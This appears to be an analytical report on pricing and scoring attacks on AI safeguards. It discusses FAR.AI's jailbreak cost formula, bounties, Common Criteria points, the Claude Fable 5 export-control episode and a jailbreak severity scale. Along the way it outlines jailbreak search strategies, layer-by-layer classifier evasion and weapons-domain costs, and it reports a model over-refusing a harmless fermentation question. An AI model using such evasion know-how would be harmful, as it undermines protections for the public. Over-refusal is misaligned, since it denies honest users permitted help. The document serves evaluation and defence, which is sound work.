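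No published result shows that developers of AI safeguards have anything comparable. The roughly fortyfold rise in the time AISI's experts needed would equal a little over 5 bits if the two tests had measured the same kind of work, but AISI did not report how much the developers had spent on the safeguards. Account bans can make attacks harder, but only in rough proportion to how strict the bans are. If a developer halves the number of suspicious requests it tolerates before a ban, an attacker may need twice as many accounts, but the developer will also ban more honest users by mistake.

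Adding layers of protection comes closest to adding bits. Suppose three classifiers each stop nine attempts in ten, and their mistakes are independent. One attempt in 1,000 then gets past all three. A fourth such classifier reduces this to one in 10,000, which increases the attacker's work tenfold and the defender's computing by a third. On these assumptions, each new layer would be worth about 3.3 bits. If each classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, all four together wrongly refuse at most 0.2%.

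These assumptions probably lead to an overestimate of the attacker's work. Classifiers trained on similar examples tend to share blind spots. If 1% of attempts exploit a weakness that all the layers share, at least 1% of attempts succeed, however many layers the developer adds. Attackers may also be able to learn which layer stopped them. If they can adjust one part of an attempt without undoing the rest, they can defeat the layers in turn, as a solver works out a letter-replacement cipher one letter at a time. Three layers would then take about 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts instead of 1,000, and a fourth would add only ten. Developers can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request.

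Developers could measure how much protection a layer adds by having comparable red teams attack one, two and three layers, with the same questions and the same number of hours. Anthropic's successive bounties cannot be used to measure this, because more than the classifiers changed between them.

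## Measuring what an attack on AI safeguards costs

An attacker pays for labour, computing and accounts, and a price could combine all three. In July 2026, FAR.AI published an unusually explicit estimate based on its test of 1,500 prepared jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues report that a random search found universal jailbreaks for about $58 each on the weakest of four flagship models. They put the price above $14,200 for the two strongest. The $58 is the average amount spent, whereas the $14,200 is a statistical lower limit that depends heavily on the size of the test.

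### How FAR.AI builds up the price

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who already has FAR.AI's pool of candidate jailbreaks and pays only the developer's fee for each request. The attacker takes the candidates in random order and tests each one in two steps:

1. **Screen.** The attacker tries the candidate on 8 harmful requests from one domain and drops it unless at least 4 succeed.
2. **Confirm.** The attacker tests a surviving candidate on more requests, up to a total of 103, and accepts it if at least 75% succeed.

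The attacker stops at the first accepted candidate. The expected cost is

C = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (N / W) × R.

- **c** is the average price of one request.
- **K₁** is the number of screening requests, 8, and **K₂** is the number needed for confirmation, 103.
- **s** is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen.
- **N** is the number of candidates in the pool.
- **W** is the number of candidates in the pool that would be expected to pass both steps.
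- **R** is a correction for near-duplicates, equal to 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common and larger if they overlap.

Suppose that a request costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, and 10 candidates in a pool of 1,000 are universal jailbreaks. The attacker then sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate and tries about 1,000 / 10 = 100 candidates. If R is 2.8, the cost is

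0.05 × 17.5 × 100 × 2.8 = $245.

Screening saves most of the money. Without it, the attacker would send 103 requests for every candidate, and the same search would cost about $1,440. In FAR.AI's results, screening lowers the median price across the five domains from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5 and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shortening the screen from eight requests to three lowers the medians further, to $122 and $285.

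### The correction for near-duplicates

FAR.AI assembles its candidates from 67 building blocks, so many of them are variations on one idea. To calculate R, Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two candidates as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either. They ignore blocks that every candidate contains. If k candidates are equally likely to succeed and the average overlap between pairs is r, the correction simplifies to

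R = 1 + (k − 1)r.

Ten jailbreaks with an average overlap of 20% give 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, the value used above.

The attacker Timm and colleagues describe draws candidates at random and stops at the first success. With ten working candidates among 1,000, this takes about 100 draws, whether the ten exploit distinct weaknesses or versions of the same one. The attacker in the example would therefore expect to pay $87.50, not $245. Timm and colleagues reason that distinct weaknesses leave a model more exposed and should make it cheaper to break, but overlap matters more after a repair, when one fix may block all ten candidates.

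The correction also makes the estimated price depend little on how many jailbreaks work. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates succeeded instead of 10, with the same average overlap, R would rise to 20.8 and the estimate would fall only from $245 to $182. The attacker's actual expected cost would fall to $8.75, about a tenth of what it was.

### The July 2026 results

FAR.AI drew 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random, and one experienced red teamer specified another 500. The counts below cover jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

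| Model | Random search (1,000) | Expert guidance (500) | Average spent per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No finds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No finds |

The counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many candidates. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. At these rates, an expert would usually need only a few attempts, and the fees would be negligible compared with the expert's wages.

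FAR.AI also used its formula to estimate a price for each domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | No finds | No finds |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattack | $206 | $581 |

The choice of method changes which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the price of a cyberattack jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and calls cyberattack that model's weakest domain. The $24 appears to be a simple average, like the $58, with no correction for overlap. Under the formula, cyberattack is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found jailbreaks. As Timm and colleagues say, the choice of method does not change how the models rank, but a developer deciding which domain to repair first would reach opposite conclusions from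 the two methods.

FAR.AI's claim that prices vary "over a hundredfold" also mixes methods, since it compares the $58 average with the $14,200 limit. The gap is still large using the formula alone, with the limit at 69 to 139 times the price for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds rather than a price. For chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If each attempt cost 10 cents and succeeded independently, one success would cost about $1.75 on the Google model and $7 on the OpenAI one. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices for universal jailbreaks, because they cover a single harmful answer and leave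 out the work of devising the attacks.

### What the $14,200 limit means

With no universal jailbreak in the pool, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues set W to about 3 to get a finite one, which means an attacker would have to try at least a third of the pool on average. By the same rule, 1,000 hours without a breach imply an average of at least 333 hours per breach. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many candidates and again found nothing, the lower limit on the price would have doubled to $28,400 with no change in the models.

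Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. But this minimum is for the average cost, and a lucky attacker can spend much less. If the average is exactly $14,200, someone who spends a tenth of that has about a 10% chance of success.

The limit of $14,200, which is the same with and without screening, may also be too high for the attacker that FAR.AI describes. If nearly every candidate fails the screen, as seems likely on a well-defended model, a screening attacker sends about 8 requests per candidate instead of 103, and by the formula the limit should be around $1,100. FAR.AI appears to have assumed that nearly every candidate goes on to full confirmation. The limit is also the same for all four models wherever FAR.AI found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, although the formula uses each model's own price per request.

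Overlap among candidates weakens the evidence further. FAR.AI spread its random candidates evenly over 23 core strategies, about 43 per strategy. If a classifier recognises one strategy, all 43 may fail together, so 1,000 failures provide less information than 1,000 independent failures. R cannot correct for this because it measures overlap only among candidates with some chance of success.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to fixed attacks, which the attacker prepares in advance and does not adjust in response to the model. GPT-5.5 also withstood all 1,500 candidates, yet AISI had broken an earlier version of the model's cyber safeguards in six hours that spring. Even if four people had each worked for six hours at $200 an hour, their labour would have cost $4,800. The versions differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows how a model can pass FAR.AI's test and still cost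 much less than $14,200 to break by other means.

### Why a stricter threshold lowers the price

Timm and colleagues report that the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak falls as the threshold for success rises from 60% to 90% of requests. The real cost can't fall this way, because any jailbreak that meets the 90% threshold also meets the 60% one.

The cost falls partly because the confirmation test needs fewer requests at a higher threshold. The test has to distinguish a jailbreak exactly at the threshold from one that is 10 percentage points better. At a threshold of 60%, distinguishing 60% from 70% takes 142 requests. At 90%, the test takes only 25, because the better jailbreak would be perfect and never fail. Timm and colleagues attribute the lower cost to this smaller test and to fewer candidates passing. But when fewer candidates pass, the attacker has to search for longer,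 which should raise the cost.

The correction for near-duplicates hides most of that rise. Take a pool of 1,000 candidates in which 100 meet the 60% threshold and 50 meet the 90% threshold, with an average overlap of 20% and a 10% chance of passing the screen. At 5 cents a request, the formula gives

60%: 0.05 × 21.4 × 10 × 20.8 = $223

90%: 0.05 × 9.7 × 20 × 10.8 = $105.

The number of candidates the attacker tries doubles from 10 to 20, but R falls by almost half, which nearly cancels the increase. The smaller confirmation test halves the estimate. The estimate therefore partly measures how hard it is to prove that a jailbreak is reliable. Someone who only wants answers to ten particular questions has little need for that proof and can ask the questions directly.

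### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI says in its announcement that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. The figures leave out several items, some of which would raise the price and others would lower it.

| Missing item | Effect on the attacker's real cost |
|---|---|
| Building the attack toolkit | Raises it for anyone who doesn't have one |
| Skilled labour | Adds wages but greatly reduces the number of requests |
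| Recognising a correct answer | Raises it, especially for novices |
| Banned accounts and identity checks | Raise it |
| Adaptive attacks | Lower it where fixed attacks fail |
| Copying someone else's jailbreak | Lowers it to almost nothing |
| Skipping the confirmation test | Lowers it |

The toolkit may not be a large obstacle. FAR.AI says some successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes. Combining and testing them automatically takes more skill, but an attacker only has to write the program once and can share it. FAR.AI's graders may be harder to replace, since a novice without the graders' lists of harmful details might not notice that an answer is useless.

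Skilled labour is probably the largest missing cost for the best-defended models. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says his team needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Three 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, before any fees. Gleave also says adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out, can be much more powerful but cost more in fees. An attacker would have little reason to use them on Grok 4.5, where the cheap attacks work, but they may be the only practical option against the best-defended models.

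Gleave says account bans currently add little to the cost of an attack because people can buy new accounts from resellers. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 before an account can use the newest model. In the worked example, the attacker needs 1,750 requests, before correcting for near-duplicates, and pays $87.50 in fees. If the developer banned an account after every 250 requests and kept the deposit, the attacker would need seven accounts and lose $3,500, which is 40 times the fees, without any improvement in the classifiers. Honest users could spend their deposits on ordinary use, but some could not afford to pay $500 in advance, and any banned by mistake would need a way to get their money back.

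The price of an attack also doesn't measure how much the safeguards inconvenience honest users. Claude Fable 5 blocked all of FAR.AI's harmful requests before it began to answer when they were put plainly. But Gleave reports that when he asked it how sake is fermented, it treated the question as a biological risk and passed him to a less capable model. Evaluations should therefore report the refusal rate alongside either the price of an attack or the time to breach.

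### A minimum standard without a price

FAR.AI published its results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against listed common jailbreak techniques and their combinations. No known or easily discovered attack of this kind should reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI bases the standard on defences that other companies have publicly described and already use, so a developer can't easily claim that it is impossible to meet.

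The standard sets no minimum price. Timm and colleagues label prices in their tables as weak below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that, but they do not connect these bands to what any attacker could afford. A lone student might be unable to spend $4,000, while a criminal group could easily pay $10,000.

Timm and colleagues say that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. Failing is more informative than passing, because it shows that an attacker can succeed with techniques that other developers already stop. Developers can also train against the public list of techniques, which will raise scores faster than it raises resistance to other attacks. FAR.AI plans to update the list, which it must do for passing to remain meaningful.

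### The market price of a flaw

Instead of adding up an attacker's expenses, a developer could offer a reward and see whether anyone claims it. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed this as a way to measure software security. He defined the "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in a system, and argued that rewards could limit it from both sides:

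- If a company pays $1,000 for a flaw, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same amount, so the cost to break is at most $1,000.
- If a company offers $1,000 for every new flaw, repairs each one it learns of, and eventually receives no more reports, the cost to break is at least $1,000.

Schechter's example of a lower limit was the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys used in its encryption. He also suggested raising the reward gradually so that the company would not overpay for easy flaws. *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) proposed a market for defect reports and measured quality by the price that competition among testers produced.

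A price set this way includes costs that FAR.AI leaves out, because testers have to account for their own wages, tools and failed attempts. It also requires no assumptions about overlap or confirmation. But it depends on testers competing freely, and AI bounties differ from free competition in important ways.

AI developers set the rewards for breaking their safeguards themselves, so equal rewards don't show that two companies' safeguards are equally hard to break. Anthropic's first bounty on its classifiers offered up to $15,000, and in May 2025 the company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. In July 2025, OpenAI also offered $25,000, for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions. It offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten with several jailbreaks, so it was willing to pay $15,000 more for a single jailbreak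 that worked on every question.

Wheeler (2013) describes an extreme case from ordinary software, in which Yahoo reportedly paid $12.50 for each flaw, as a discount code for its own shop of T-shirts, cups and pens. A security executive he quotes said that sellers could get a much higher price on the black market. Yahoo chose the $12.50 price, so it is almost no evidence of how hard the flaws were to find.

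### Why an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence

An unclaimed reward may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the reward was too small to attract capable people. Participants spent 4,720 hours on Anthropic's first bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of success was constant, this implies with 95% confidence that a breach takes at least 1,570 hours on average. Someone working for the top reward of $15,000 could then expect less than $10 an hour. Experts can earn far more elsewhere, so those most likely to succeed had little financial reason to continue.

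Competition reduces the incentive further when only the first team to succeed is paid. If five equally skilled teams compete for $25,000, each has a 20% chance of winning and an expected reward of $5,000, so none has a financial reason to take part if the search would cost it more than that. The $25,000 could therefore go unclaimed even if the safeguard costs only $6,000 to break.

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) analysed Schechter's proposal as an auction and found several problems. Testers have to learn the product before they can look for flaws, and they spend this effort whether or not they find anything. They may agree among themselves not to report flaws until the reward rises. They may also report a flaw to the developer and then sell it to someone who can use it before the developer repairs it. A tester who expects a better price on the black market may not report a flaw at all.

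Ozment suggests remedies for some of these problems. High early rewards would help attract testers, and a trusted third party could verify reports and hold the money, so testers wouldn't have to rely on the developer to pay. The developer could also withhold part of a reward if someone exploits the flaw before it is fixed. AI developers could adopt all of these remedies, but Ozment concedes they would not eliminate resale or collusion.

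Comparing a bounty's reward with criminal profit works poorly for weapons. Ozment explains that a rational criminal who could steal $1,000 with a flaw would prefer a legal reward of $1,000. But raising the reward would not make someone who wants to kill many people hand over a jailbreak, because money is not their goal. A high reward may still attract honest experts who find the flaw first, so a bounty can improve a safeguard even when it fails to measure the safeguard's strength.

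Schechter's idea also needs adjusting because people can share jailbreaks. He notes that a system costing $1,000 to break protects $100 from a thief only if the thief can't spread that cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak that costs $25,000 to find would cost 500 users only $50 each if they split the expense, so its price would discourage the first attacker much more than the others. However, sharing a jailbreak can also make it less useful. Gleave compares jailbreaks to undisclosed software flaws, which tend to lose their value once heavy use reveals them to the defender.

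An unclaimed bounty is more persuasive when the developer also publishes what participants could expect to earn, how many took part, how experienced they were and how many hours they spent. Assessors can then use the hours to calculate a limit on the difficulty instead of assuming that the difficulty equals the reward.

### Cheaper requests

FAR.AI's price is proportional to c, the cost of a request. If developers cut their fees by 90%, the $14,200 limit would fall to $1,420 and the worked example from $245 to $24.50, even if the safeguards and attacks stayed the same. A model that writes long chains of reasoning costs more per request, so it appears harder to break than an equally well-protected model with short answers.

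FAR.AI's comparison shows this effect. Multiplying the average cost per jailbreak by the number of jailbreaks gives about $3,700 for the random search on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for the one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini search cost 37% more, even though fewer of its jailbreaks reached the full final test. Gemini's average cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times Grok's. Grok's larger number of jailbreaks accounts for a factor of 3.5, and the higher spending on Gemini accounts for a factor of about 1.4.

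Cryptographers avoid this problem by reporting the number of operations separately from the price of computing. AI testers could likewise report the number of requests and the amount of text the attacker has to buy, then add a dollar figure with its date. The attacker in the worked example needs 1,750 requests whether each costs 5 cents or half a cent.

Lower fees matter less when most of the cost is labour. In the example of an expert who works for three weeks, fees of $500 are 4% of the total, so cutting them to a tenth would save less than 4%. But if a program can replace the expert by sending more requests, the attacker pays for requests instead of labour. The total cost then falls with the price of requests, and a dollar estimate can go out of date as soon as a developer changes its prices.

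## Scoring scales that combine time, skill and breadth

A dollar estimate of an attack's cost changes whenever wages or request prices change. Laboratories that certify security products instead give points for the time, skill and resources that an attack needs. Anthropic proposed a points scale for jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after its newest model had been off the market for almost three weeks because of a dispute with the US government over one jailbreak.

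### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. A laboratory attacks the product and rates each attack by its "attack potential", meaning the effort and resources it requires. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns points on five factors, with these main steps:

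| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week 1, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

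"Window of opportunity" means how much access to the product the attacker needs and how hard it is to get that access unnoticed. Restricted knowledge is what a company shares under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is what only a few people inside the company know.

Suppose that an expert takes three weeks to break into an invented electricity meter. The expert needs a restricted manual, a specialised device for reading the meter's chip, and several days alone with a meter, which counts as moderate access. The attack scores

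4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21 points.

The laboratory then converts the points into the strongest class of attacker that the product can resist. Smartcards have their own version of the method, with higher cut-offs:

| The product resists attackers of | General method | Smartcard method |
|---|---|---|
| No rated level | 0–9 points | 0–15 points |
| Basic potential | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic potential | 14–19 | 21–24 |
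| Moderate potential | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High potential | 25 or more | 31 or more |

An attack score of 21 points means the meter resists attackers of Moderate potential, provided the laboratory finds no easier attack. If it finds a second attack that scores 12, the meter resists only attackers of Basic potential, because an attacker will choose the easier attack.

Most AI safeguards would score low on this scale. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. An attack that takes less than a week scores at most 1 point for time, and one by a team with several kinds of expertise scores 8 for skill. If the team needed only public knowledge and ordinary computers and had unlimited access, the total would be at most 9, one point short of the Basic level. Monitoring and account bans could add 10 points if they made access "difficult" in the scheme's sense, which would raise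 the total to as much as 19, the top of the Enhanced-Basic range.

### Scoring discovery and repetition separately

The general method combines the work of finding an attack with the work of carrying it out. The smartcard method scores them separately, as an identification phase and an exploitation phase, and adds the results. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, compares the two methods for a standards body that deals with secure chips and devices. These are the smartcard factors most relevant to software:

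| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
| Equipment | 1 (standard) to 7 | 2 to 8 |

The remaining factors concern physical work, such as how many cards the attacker destroys. Time counts for more in the second phase because an attack that takes four months per card threatens few cardholders, even if everyone knows how to do it.

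With jailbreaks, discovery may take an expert days, while reuse takes a novice seconds. Suppose that experts in several fields work for seven months to find a universal jailbreak, using public knowledge and standard equipment, and that any layman can then copy it. The general method gives

19 + 8 = 27 points,

so the safeguard resists attackers of High potential, the best possible result. Under the smartcard method, finding the jailbreak earns 6 for time, 7 for expertise and 1 for equipment, or 14 points. Repeating it earns at most 3 for time and 2 for equipment, or 5 points. The total is at most 19, and the safeguard resists only Basic attackers. A longer search wouldn't help, because time and expertise are already at their maximum. Any jailbreak that experts can find from public information, and that laymen can copy within a day, stays at or below that level.

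The smartcard result is more accurate for a jailbreak that has spread. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past the newer model's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts in every domain tested. They needed almost no effort to discover the jailbreak, so the only effort left was in repeating it.

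The method is too harsh in another respect. As O'Donoghue points out, smartcards are often hard or impossible to update, while manufacturers regularly patch connected devices. Once an attack on a card is public, the cards stay vulnerable until the issuer replaces them. A developer who patches a jailbreak forces attackers to find another, and a single score from either method doesn't show how often they have to do so.

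Attacks with several parts are also hard to score. O'Donoghue gives the example of an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone chip, which combined four flaws. Each flaw on its own earned 6 to 8 points for identification. Adding them gives 24 to 32 points, anywhere from Enhanced-Basic to High, but counts the same expert's skill four times. Scoring only the hardest flaw would ignore most of the work. A jailbreak that has to get past refusal training, a classifier and monitoring poses the same problem, so testers should score the whole attack and count the skill once.

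### Whether time and skill can be added

Adding the scores into a single total makes time and skill interchangeable. Under the general method, an expert who works for a month scores 10 (6 for skill and 4 for time), and so does a layman who works for three months (0 for skill and 10 for time). These may be equally serious obstacles for some products, but a layman is unlikely to find a new mathematical attack on a cipher in three months, or even with far more time. The total also doesn't show which attackers a safeguard stops. Almost every student would be kept out by a safeguard that takes a month of expert work, while one that takes three months of unskilled work would keep out an impatient expert.

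Adding the points would be easier to defend if each point multiplied the effort by a fixed amount, as bits do in cryptography. The points for time don't work this way. Doubling the time from one month to two adds 3 points, but doubling it from three months to six adds 7. Each month beyond the first is worth 2 or 3 points, so an expert's skill in effect counts for about as much as two extra months of work.

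Certifiers limit the damage from these trade-offs in practice, but they don't correct the trade-offs themselves. A laboratory scores particular attacks that its testers have carried out or worked out in detail, so it rarely has to compare a hypothetical layman with a hypothetical expert. The smartcard method has a "not practical" entry for attacks that nobody could complete in a useful time, and easy ratings on other factors cannot offset it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the European smartcard rules with a chapter of example attacks, which gives laboratories common cases to compare with their own. FMV, the Swedish agency that certifies products, also requires evaluators to report remaining weaknesses that an attacker one category higher could exploit. A buyer of a product certified against Basic attackers therefore learns about weaknesses that take Enhanced-Basic potential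 to exploit.

These practices mainly make laboratories' scores agree with one another. This is useful because a buyer can then compare two certified products even if the points have no natural meaning. Such agreement depends on a community of experts who share details of attacks. O'Donoghue's group admits at most two people from each member organisation, under a confidentiality agreement. AI developers would need a similar arrangement before a "Moderate" rating from one company meant the same as a "Moderate" from another.

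O'Donoghue also outlines levels for software that describe the attacker instead of using a sum. A product resists low-level attacks if it withstands people with little expertise on the target, limited time and public tools. At the medium level, attackers still have limited time, but they have significant expertise and tools they have adapted themselves. At the advanced level, they have high expertise and significant time. With these levels, one factor can't make up for another. They also fit the attackers in Anthropic's policy better than a sum does, because the policy also describes attackers by their training, numbers and funds.

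### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Within days, US officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of those partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

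On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, as The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model, and says the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

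The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on July 1, with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques. It also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

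### What each side was measuring

The government published little about how serious it thought the bypass was. CNAS quotes the administration as describing a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", but the quote includes no measure of severity. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing, when the controls ended, that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The quoted statement doesn't include the standard the model had to meet. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so the department could act without first deciding how difficult a jailbreak should be.

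Anthropic first called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report, it argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because anyone could have found those flaws with weaker models, namely GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, their general weakness is unlikely to have been the reason for the controls.

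Willison (2026) quotes an account in which Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, says Anthropic gave her a copy of the report to appraise, without payment. He also quotes the argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a developer couldn't remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at fixing bugs. On this view, the safeguard had correctly let useful work through.

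The matter is less clear-cut under the four categories of request, from prohibited to benign, that Anthropic set out in early July. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers often block only as a safety margin. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits this category. But exploit development is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic expects to block, and the demonstration code looks like a small example of it. The safeguards may therefore have failed by Anthropic's own rules even though the attacker gained nothing. An official who asks whether the model did something it should have refused, and a developer who asks whether the answer was useful to a criminal, can disagree about the same evidence.

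### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, just after Fable 5's return. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the project is meant to measure how much harm a jailbreak could lead to, not only whether someone can find one.

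The scale scores a jailbreak on four factors:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
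- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

An assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

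This total sets the minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for example, when the jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, when the developer has no way to fix it soon, or when it can be combined with other known problems. One of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A harmless database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

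Severity also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, before any other tool could. That would have been a large capability gain. A model that finds the same flaw today adds no capability because every scanner detects it, so the rating falls to CJS-0.

Anthropic is much less specific about responses. The partners' stated aims include agreeing on how developers should respond to jailbreaks, but in *Redeploying Fable 5* Anthropic commits to a response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. It promises to "immediately begin" deploying preliminary mitigations once it has confirmed the severity, but sets no deadline for ending access. It also promises to set up a team that watches the main reporting channels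 around the clock. For less severe jailbreaks, a company could agree on a rating of CJS-2 and still take as long as it liked to fix the problem.

That discretion already causes disputes. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to his organisation's reports but contest their severity and set repair times on their own. A shared scale may help resolve disagreements about severity, though less if the developer whose model was jailbroken also does the scoring. For this reason, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recommends moving the scale to an independent standards organisation.

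The newsletter's comparison with CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for ordinary software flaws, also casts doubt on using scores to guide action. CVSS gave companies a common language, but Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and replaced it with a decision process that uses more context. The base score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on context, since the same jailbreak is far less dangerous in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that controls live infrastructure.

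In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a framework modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four factors, so the proposal may be a successor to the July draft or a parallel effort.

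### Rating the June jailbreak

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak is CJS-0. Widely available models could produce everything in the report, so the capability gain is zero and the other three scores don't affect the rating.

That conclusion rests on the outputs that Amazon's researchers happened to obtain. If the same technique would also have worked on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, the capability gain was higher. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest model, but rerunning the reported cases on weaker models can't establish that for cases nobody tried. An assessor should apply the jailbreak to tasks on which the weaker models fail. The assessor should also check whether the weaker models found the reported flaws by themselves or only after a hint about where to look, since the search can take most of the effort.

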